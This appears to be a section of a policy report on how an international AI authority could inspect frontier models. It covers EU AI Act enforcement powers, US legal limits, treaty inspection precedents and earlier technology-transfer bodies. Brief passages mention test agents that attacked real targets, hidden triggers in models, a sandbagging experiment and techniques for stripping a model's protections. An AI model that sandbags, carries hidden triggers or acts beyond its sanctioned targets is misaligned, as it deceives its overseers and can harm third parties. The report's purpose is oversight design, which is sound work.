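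Better drafting cannot prevent withdrawal, because a developer can promise six months' notice before it ends an agreement but cannot promise to disobey its own government. The authority could at least ask each developer to announce within a day that it has withheld a model, and to name any government that asked it to. The September request became public only because someone told Politico. With such a clause, other governments would have known before the model was in use that AISI had not tested it, and why. The US government could forbid the announcement too, but it would have to issue an order, which is harder to deny and easier to challenge in court than a request.

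## Legal powers to demand access

A developer can end a voluntary agreement whenever it likes, but when a law gives inspectors a right of access to a model, the developer must grant it or accept a penalty. The strongest such law is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

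Before that date the Commission depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. In May OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but the talks had not reached a stage where a spokesman would discuss access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### From a question to a fine

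The European Commission publishes the Act article by article. An investigation of a frontier model could go through four of them:

1. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to test the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do it, and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". The AI Office can go straight to testing when it is investigating a risk to the whole Union, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.
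3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk that the test revealed. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under *Article 101*, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request for information or obstructing a test is enough to incur a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

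How much a developer risks by keeping inspectors out depends on its sales. The percentage-based fine exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. A company with a powerful model and few customers would risk a fine of only €15 million, probably much less than it spent on training, and would lose little if the Commission banned it from the market.

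Models on the market before August 2025 will not face full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Few of them will still be near the frontier by then.

### What the Commission may ask to see

The Act left it unclear how much access "further appropriate technical means" could include. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to cover the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

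An evaluator needs a version of the model without protections, and the model's raw reasoning, to show that the model is probably incapable of something, but the regulation does not expressly mention either. The Commission could argue that filters are constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, which the regulation forbids. A developer could dispute that in court while its model was on sale. A treaty could avoid the dispute by naming both.

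The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. This protects secret test questions, but it could also hide the use of a stolen evaluator login. An authority with this power should keep its own log of evaluators' activity, especially given that AISI took three days to notice that agents in its July tests were attacking real targets.

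Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research now have staff inside developers, so some of the most experienced evaluators may find it hard to qualify. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons for objecting, but cannot veto the appointment.

Companies get some protection in return. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and the Commission must guard the developer's business secrets. Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the law.

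None of these articles gives officials the right to enter a building to test a model. Mondaq explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people under a separate article, 75a, which covers certain AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. A national court that authorises force for such an inspection may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. No EU law lets officials enter an office in San Francisco by force, but if an American developer refuses access, the EU can fine it or exclude it from the European market.

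### The first three months

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for both subjects together. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

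On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, as the EU AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

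Any power to demand information is seriously limited by what a company knows. A fine can deter it from lying, but it cannot report an incident it has not noticed. An inspector with access to the logs might find the incident.

Virkkunen said that questions were the first step and that a formal investigation might follow. Three months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still analysing the first replies. It was also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A right to inspect weights is of little use without facilities to run them and people who know how. An international authority would face the same delay if governments gave it legal powers before giving it a laboratory and staff.

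The authority also could not simply use the EU's findings. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries under a confidentiality agreement, but the clause does not mention international bodies. The EU would probably have to amend the clause or sign an agreement that clearly covers the authority.

### Weaker powers in the United States

US law mostly requires developers to publish or report information. California's SB-53 requires frontier developers to publish their risk frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027 (Sofi 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). Neither law specifically covers tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Illinois has an audit law, and in October 2026 a US task force demanded incident reports. Audits and reports can reveal a good deal, but they don't entitle a foreign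 inspector to run a test, and a state government cannot promise other countries access on behalf of the United States.

The White House accord of September creates no legal duty. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States compared the accord with the agreements that committee makes companies sign. He wrote that those agreements must be verifiable and enforceable, whereas the accord records only what the companies "believe" each of them "should" do. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke a public promise. That penalty would come only after the breach and would cover only what the company had promised.

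OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. Developers could still learn something useful from the tests, but a government could make the law ineffective by underfunding CAISI, without a vote to repeal it.

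The November elections made federal legislation more likely. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he thinks would be hard. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress cannot make a president ratify one.

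### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, so an international inspector gains access to a private company through its government. The state agrees to admit inspectors and passes a law requiring companies to do the same. When inspectors announce a visit, national officials notify the company and escort the inspectors. A company that refuses access breaks its country's law, and its government punishes it.

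Without those steps, even an experienced inspectorate has no power over a company. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, studies how AI could help people design toxic chemicals, but Sofi points out that it cannot make a developer in San Francisco hand over its test results on chemical weapons.

The chemical and nuclear treaties provide four models for a right of entry.

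| Inspection | Notice | Where inspectors may go | What the state may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit to a chemical plant | 48 hours for plants handling the riskier industrial chemicals, 120 hours for the rest | The declared plant | Areas and records unrelated to the declared activity |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team enters the country | The place that the accusing state names, declared or not | Sensitive items, if it tries to answer the suspicion another way |
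| Routine nuclear inspection | Usually a week; 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | Agreed points in declared facilities | Access beyond those points |
| Visit under the nuclear Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and some places outside it | Commercial and weapons-related secrets, through managed access |

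The rules in the last row were introduced because those in the third row failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had regularly checked only the declared material at agreed points. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states accept separately and which gives inspectors much wider access. An AI inspector who may test only the model that a company submits is as limited as the inspectors in Iraq were. The equivalent of the two-hour rule would be a right to pick any machine in the building during a visit and find out what it is running.

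The nuclear treaties are a weaker precedent for the countries that matter most in AI. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, voluntarily accepts safeguards on its civilian facilities. Its Additional Protocol lets it exclude anything of direct national security significance. If an AI treaty had the same clause, the US government could exempt any developer whose models the armed forces used.

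A state can also refuse access and accept the consequences. In 1993 the nuclear agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. The nuclear agency cannot punish a refusal itself, as Wasil and colleagues explain. It reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Reporting refusals to the Council would do little for an AI authority, because the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

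Some proposals would grant more access than any of these treaties. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. This is attractive because it needs no new technology. But it would give each government a close view of its rival's research, so it is plausible only if both have already decided they want to slow down.

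### What American law would allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting the owner of wrongdoing if they chose the workplace under a neutral plan.

Congress followed this distinction in its 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government gets an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The convention allows this because it requires the greatest degree of access that a state's constitution permits.

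An AI authority would therefore do better in American courts if it inspected developers on a schedule than if it based inspections on accusations. A rule that inspectors visit every developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute is neutral, and no judge would have to weigh secret evidence. Congress could also require developers to consent to inspection as a condition of a licence to train large models. The authority would still want a right to make surprise visits, but in the United States those would take longer and be easier to contest.

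The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so a government that discloses them may owe compensation. It also held that a company has no claim if it handed over its data knowing that disclosure was a condition of selling its product. A law that set clear terms in advance would therefore be much safer than a demand made after a model was finished.

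The 1998 act lets a company seek compensation from the United States if an international inspector's actions take its property. Governments could give AI companies the same right, but compensation for a leaked frontier model might run to many billions of dollars. They could reduce this risk by having weights inspected on the developer's machines, since a company would have little to claim for if the inspection revealed nothing to outsiders. Companies' concerns about secrecy can also stop governments from agreeing to inspections in the first place. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of worries about proprietary information.

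Congress also wrote the Senate's ban on sending chemical samples to foreign laboratories into the 1998 act. Another section allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Other members have tolerated this since 1998. An AI treaty could still work despite a ban on exporting weights if foreign inspectors could test them inside the United States. A presidential power to refuse would do more damage, because presidents would be most tempted to use it to block inspections of the most capable models.

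Export controls could stop a foreign inspector even on American soil, because the June order required a licence before any foreigner could use the two Anthropic models. A warrant to enter the building would not have given the inspector permission to use them. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

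American export regulations already have a licence exception for items needed for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commerce Department could write a similar one for AI inspectors, but a later administration could delete it, so it would be better for Congress to put the exception in a statute. Rasser wants a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with a path to recognising the work of allies' agencies. That would help British or Japanese inspectors sooner than it would help an authority with Chinese staff.

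### Why compulsory licensing does not reach weights

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a government may let someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually after an attempt to negotiate with the owner, who must receive adequate payment. Some campaigners for wider access to technology want governments to do the same with AI.

Compulsory licensing is effective for patents because the owner has already published how the invention works, so a competent manufacturer can make it once the licence removes the legal barrier. A closed model's weights, by contrast, are secret. Permission to use them is useless without a copy, and a patent licence does not oblige the developer to supply one.

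Unwritten know-how is even harder to obtain. Engineers learn from failed training runs which data to leave out, when to stop and how to recover from a fault, and much of this never appears in a patent or manual. A court that can order a company to produce documents can hardly make its engineers teach well. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, but other manufacturers still lacked its production process.

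A government that wants to inspect a model needs a power to compel access, like the one in Article 92 of the EU AI Act. A government that wants its own copy would need a law forcing the developer to hand over the weights, which would raise questions of compensation and security. Even then, it would have only one version, which the developer would soon replace.

### Making market access conditional

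Countries without AI developers can still set conditions for selling to their customers. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members act together and admit AI products to their markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on a safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and to share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents.

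Companies may leave countries that demand access. Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing the regulatory environment. Leaving a larger market is more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $15 billion a year in profit and expects inspection to cost it $2 billion a year in delays, staff time and the risk of a leak. It would leave a country that supplied 10 per cent of its profit ($1.5 billion), but not a coalition that supplied 40 per cent ($6 billion).

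If the coalition's condition covered only the models on sale, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use and never submit it for inspection. The condition should instead apply to the company, so that no developer may sell any model in these markets while refusing inspection of the models it uses internally. Models with public weights would mostly escape the condition, since people can download them from anywhere, although governments could still stop businesses from selling services built on them.

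Market pressure works on a company that is free to choose, but a developer under an order like the one in June would have to break American law to satisfy foreign inspectors. The coalition could still exclude the developer's products and hope that the lost sales would make it lobby Washington. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs, and the coalition's own businesses would lose tools they had come to rely on. Conditional access therefore works well with a reluctant company or a home government that does not much care, but using it against a determined home government would mean a trade dispute with an uncertain outcome.

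Other proposals put the pressure on governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a plan by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states. To be certified, a state would have to meet the organisation's standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If a government then shielded its developers from inspection, they would lose sales abroad. The plan needs a large founding group, because a certificate is not worth much if it opens only a few small markets.

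### Leaving the inspection to national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that avoids sending foreigners into a developer's offices for every test. It would work as follows:

- National AI safety institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as training methods improve. Earlier proposals for international agreements put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.
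- Institutes or other public bodies test every model above the threshold while it is still in development, with grey-box or white-box access. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and management.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states make the developer pause.

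The treaty would not exempt an international research laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and that an international body might do some of the inspections because states would be less suspicious of it than of one another.

The plan deals well with secrecy because no weights or foreign inspectors would have to cross a border. An institute may only be able to get deep access to models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would accept its results. CAISI staff, for example, could test an American model without an export licence. Belfield suggests a similar division of labour, in which domestic regulators do the work and an international agency harmonises and monitors it.

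A government that objects only to foreign inspectors may accept this treaty, but one that objects to any inspection will not. Other countries would also have to trust an institute that takes orders from its home government. If that government silenced the institute, as the US government reportedly silenced CAISI in June, other countries would have no results to recognise. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five institutions together did similar work.

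Nuclear inspection offers a partial remedy. States keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and the international agency verifies them with independent measurements. An AI authority could do the same by repeating a sample of each institute's tests. Where it had no direct access to the model, it could send its own secret questions into a sealed computing environment and compare the scores with the institute's. The treaty would have to require each institute to share its full results, including the failures, by a fixed date.

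Governments would also have to settle who carries the burden of proof. Under the EU Act, the Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would instead require developers to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so no frontier model would pass if the institutes demanded something close to proof of safety. But if they waited for proof of danger, a developer could benefit from giving them as little access as the law allowed. A workable rule would treat missing access as a reason to withhold approval, so a developer that wanted to release a model would have to let the inspectors finish their work.

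## Technology transfer in earlier international bodies

Inspection rights leave the technology with the company that developed it, but many governments want some of it for themselves, as November's vote for the Russian resolution on access to AI showed. Technology transfer means handing over equipment, designs, rights or skills so that the recipient can use a technology itself. Governments have tried to arrange it through international bodies for seabed mining, satellites, medicines and nuclear energy. Each time, the result depended mostly on what the technology's owners stood to gain.

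### The Enterprise and the duty to sell

In the 1970s several mining companies expected large profits from nodules, lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take them all. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments signed in 1982, the minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica controls the mining. The Seabed Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would work alongside private contractors but had no ships, engineers or money.

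Annex III, Article 5 of the convention was meant to supply the technology. The International Seabed Authority (2025) still prints the article in its edition of the rules, marked as no longer applying. A company that wanted a mining contract had to promise to sell the Enterprise the technology it used, including equipment, manuals, designs, training and the legal right to use them. The duty worked as follows:

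1. The Enterprise had to try the open market first. It could turn to a contractor only if it found nothing equally efficient there on fair and reasonable commercial terms.
2. The contractor then had to offer a licence on such terms. If the two sides disagreed about what was fair, either could go to binding arbitration. A contractor that lost had 45 days to improve its offer, and after that it risked a fine or the loss of its contract.
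3. If another company owned the technology, the contractor had to get that company's written promise to supply the Enterprise too. Without the promise, the contractor could not use the technology in its mining.
4. The duty ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The Enterprise would have paid a commercial price, so this was much milder than confiscation. The third rule was harsher because a firm that only sold specialised equipment to a miner would have had to accept a customer it had not chosen or lose the sale.

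Under Annex IV, Article 11, member states were to fund the Enterprise's first mine by lending half the cost without interest and guaranteeing the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. Each state's share followed the scale for the UN's regular budget. If the mine had cost $1 billion, a country with a 25 per cent share, which the United States had at the time, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million.

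Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His government objected to compulsory sales of private technology and to limits on mining output. It also thought the United States would have too little say in the Seabed Authority's decisions. Britain and West Germany stayed out as well. A state could not join and opt out of the seabed rules it disliked, because the convention allows no reservations to them (United Nations, 1982). The convention does excuse a state from supplying information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A similar clause in an AI treaty could excuse a government from handing over almost anything about a frontier model.

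By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them came from developing countries. The states with the technology and most of the money had not ratified, so governments renegotiated. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) cancelled the duty to sell technology and the duty to pay for a mine. The Assembly's resolution adopting the agreement cites "a growing reliance on market principles". The Enterprise must now buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. If that fails, the Seabed Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help, as long as intellectual property stays protected.

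Most industrial countries then joined. The United States still has not, even though the 1994 agreement offers a seat on the Seabed Authority's Council to whichever country had the largest economy that year. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one within days.

The Enterprise does not yet operate independently. The Seabed Authority's secretariat carries out its functions, such as following metal prices and studying possible joint ventures. The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent once another miner gets approval for commercial production or someone proposes a joint venture with it. By 2025, 31 years after the agreement, the Seabed Authority had not approved any commercial mining.

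Article 5 attracted the states that hoped to receive technology and deterred several of those that had it, so the Enterprise is good evidence about who will sign a treaty. It offers little evidence about whether a duty to sell can work, because no one ever used the article. Seabed mining also turned out to be less profitable than expected, so the Enterprise would have struggled on any terms.

Two smaller kinds of transfer survived. A company that wants to explore must propose an area big enough for two mines and hand over its data on both halves. The Seabed Authority then reserves one half for the Enterprise or developing countries. Contractors must also pay to train people from developing countries, and more than 350 had been trained by December 2024, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Submission to United Nations Open-ended Informal Consultative Process* (2025). Companies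 must accept both duties to get a permit, and neither duty requires them to equip a competitor.

### Intelsat and its American manager

The satellite organisation Intelsat began on terms that suited its most powerful member, the United States. Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill recount its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the network, with Comsat as its manager.

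Votes depended on each country's expected use, which the founders estimated from its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent, and the rules kept its share above half however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 per cent of all votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could then approve a launch with their votes and no European support.

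Intelsat's members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, in return for a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data. They could own the ground stations on their territory and bid for contracts, which Comsat awarded in proportion to investment as long as price and quality were competitive. Members therefore received technology through a project they were paying for, and the firms that developed it had been hired to do so. American export rules still kept some military technology from Intelsat.

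The United States dominated Intelsat only for a time. It had promised to renegotiate the terms in order to get a quick agreement, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped its votes at 40 per cent and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own organisation, over a transition that lasted until 1979. By then the network had covered every continent for a decade. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after regional satellites and undersea cables had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed the United States' main reason for supporting it.

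Comsat eventually handed over management after a long stay, which is encouraging for an AI authority that starts out dependent on a developer. The 1964 agreement gave the handover a legal basis from the start by requiring new negotiations. An AI authority could likewise set a date for renegotiation in its first contract with a developer. But the United States had good reason to keep its promise. It wanted developing countries to use an American-led network instead of a Soviet one, and they were unlikely to do so if the system remained openly American.

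### MacAskill's plan for AI

MacAskill based a detailed plan on the precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he describes as work in progress. Governments would jointly hire one or more existing developers to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval.

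The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments and to companies, but companies would get no votes. To stop the United States from seizing the project, half the computing power would be abroad, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted weights, and it would take two-thirds of them to unlock the model.

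Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. In the main proposal they would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent, and the American share of the votes would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5 per cent. That would be enough for the United States to make every major decision alone. Adding the founders' consent requirement to the treaty would fix this.

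The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on ownership of the technology. In 1962 the US government controlled the only American rockets and could create the company that would manage the network. Today private developers have the models, the engineers and most of the chips, and the president rejects international control. Forethought acknowledges that governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites, and that AI's military uses are more important. It sees one difference in the allies' favour, which is that the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips but hardly needed allied technology for its satellites.

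Secrecy would be another problem. An online commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with several member countries could stop the technology from spreading. Splitting the encrypted weights would make them harder to steal, but it would not stop visiting engineers from passing on what they remember.

The plan would also give one organisation two conflicting jobs, training the world's most powerful models and deciding who else could train them. Intelsat ran satellites but never had to decide whether anyone's satellites were too dangerous to launch. The training runs in MacAskill's project would be perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. He admits that this would speed up AI development, but accepts it because the project could then stop and start as it chose. An independent overseer would still have to inspect the project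 itself.

### Medicine pools and the mRNA hub

In May 2020 the World Health Organization and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool. They asked the owners of vaccines, drugs and tests to share their patents, data and manufacturing know-how with producers everywhere. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, dismissed the idea as nonsense. Public research bodies in Spain and the United States contributed some technologies, but hardly any companies did, and none of the leading Western vaccine makers took part. The Taiwanese company Medigen offered its vaccine in 2023, after the emergency had ended.

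The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, has done much better by asking companies for less. It negotiates one drug at a time. A company licenses its patent for an agreed list of countries, mostly poor ones, and the pool passes the licence on to generic manufacturers. The company keeps its sales in rich countries and may collect royalties elsewhere. Generic makers with such licences supply many of the HIV drugs that poorer countries use. In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer, which had stayed out of the WHO's pool, licensed their covid pills through this one. Pfizer's licence covered 95 countries with about 53 per cent of the world's population.

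The products differ as well as the terms. A pill is much easier to copy than a vaccine, because making a vaccine requires cell lines or delicate equipment, and staff who know why a batch failed. Frontier AI is closer to the vaccine, because so much of the know-how for building it is unwritten.

The mRNA hub in South Africa tested whether a manufacturer could reproduce a vaccine without help from the technology's owner. The WHO announced the hub in June 2021, centred on a small company called Afrigen. Moderna and Pfizer would not share their production methods, so Afrigen worked from public information about Moderna's vaccine and had a laboratory-scale version by February 2022. Making it in commercial quantities and proving it safe took much longer. Demand for covid vaccines fell in the meantime, and the hub turned to other diseases. It still trains manufacturers from other developing countries,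 and that training may matter more in the next pandemic than the vaccine it copied.

Producing a first batch in eight months is impressive, but a vaccine doesn't change while someone copies it. By the time a team had rebuilt a frontier model from published research, it would have last year's model. That may be good enough for a country that wants its own capable AI service, but it would be of little use to an authority that has to judge a model before its release.

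### Nuclear material and the deals that bypassed the agency

The first and boldest plan came in March 1946, when advisers to the US government, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. States could do only harmless work, under licence. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because mining uranium for power looks much like mining it for bombs, and because an agency that only policed others would neither attract good scientists nor keep up with the field.

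In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations, adding punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the American ones destroyed first, because it would otherwise have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its weapons. The plan had failed long before the first Soviet test in 1949.

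In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan. States would give nuclear material to an international agency, which would pass it on for peaceful use and check that recipients did not make weapons. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In 1959 the agency arranged its first supply, three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor.

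Few countries bought nuclear materials through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States had begun to sign bilateral deals in 1955, before the agency existed, and soon had them with dozens of countries. Buyers could get the reactor, the fuel and the training together, often on generous terms. Suppliers won orders for their own manufacturers and gained influence that they would have lost by going through the agency. Canada gave India a reactor on a promise of peaceful use, without international inspection, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

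Nuclear supply became a serious means of pressure only in the 1970s, when the main exporters began to agree on common conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency eventually got its own fuel store in Kazakhstan, and the first uranium arrived there in 2019. The store holds enough to fill one large reactor and is for countries whose normal supply has failed.

An AI authority that promised members access to models or chips could be bypassed in the same way. Some people now associated with the Trump administration want to spread American AI abroad to counter rivals, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of research at the think tank GovAI. A country that can get cheap models from Washington or Beijing without inspection has little reason to accept inspection in exchange for them. The exporters would first have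 to agree among themselves to require inspection, and the two largest are rivals.

### What an AI authority needs handed over

The Enterprise needed mining technology because it was supposed to mine. An authority that only oversees AI doesn't need to train frontier models, so it can ask for much less.

| What could change hands | Does the authority need it? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software, ordinary tasks and scoring methods | Yes, its own copy | Models may learn published tasks in training |
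| Dangerous test questions and ways to remove a model's protections | Yes, for a few vetted staff | Attackers could use them |
| The use of finished models | Yes, for tests and for reading large sets of records | The developer or its government can cut off access |
| Training code, data and records | To read at the developer's site, but not to keep | Others could train dangerous models with fewer chips |
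| Chips | A small cluster | The exporting country can refuse replacements |

Testing software is the easiest to share. Since 2024, AISI has given away Inspect, the program it uses to run evaluations, so a new institute doesn't have to write its own. A new institute mostly lacks experience, such as knowing that a third of the targets in a hacking test may be impossible to break. It would learn faster by repeating AISI's tests with AISI's staff than by reading the manual.

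Some testing tools, such as training examples that strip away a model's protections or a good set of questions about biological weapons, would help an attacker. Sending these to every member would spread the danger the authority was founded to contain. The authority could share the software with all members and restrict the dangerous material to a small number of staff.

An international authority would need to use finished models. METR had to use one of OpenAI's own models to read most of the records from the Hugging Face attack. An authority with access to models from several developers could use one company's model to read the evidence about another company's model.

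A training recipe covers the choice of data, the order in which a model learns from it, the training settings and the fixes for common failures. Inspectors may need to read one to check a limit on compute or look for a hidden trigger, but they can do so on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

Giving recipes to member states would weaken any limit on compute. If a recipe cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a country with 1,000 chips could do what used to take 3,000, and no chip register would show any change. A government could also pass the recipe on without anyone noticing, and nobody could take it back.

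Oppenheimer's group would have objected that inspectors who never build anything fall behind. The objection is reasonable, because someone who has never trained a large model may not know which log to ask for. The authority could train small models, including deliberately faulty ones like those in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues. It could also hire people who have worked on large models. These steps would keep its staff competent without giving the authority its own frontier model, though the staff might understand the newest training methods less well than the people they inspect.

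### Access as the price of accepting limits

Many people argue that poorer states will accept limits on AI only if they get access to the technology in return. Their best precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country joined. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors in, and were promised help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology under Article IV. Many governments would see an AI treaty that offered only restrictions as a way for the leading countries to keep their lead.

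Clare and colleagues describe three things that rich states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips and training; the use of finished systems; and the money that AI earns. They note that access could be conditional on meeting safety standards, as it would be in MacAskill's plan. Under that plan, countries in good standing would get cheap, restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and the reserved 10 per cent of the project's shares. Half of those shares would be divided equally among countries and half according to population.

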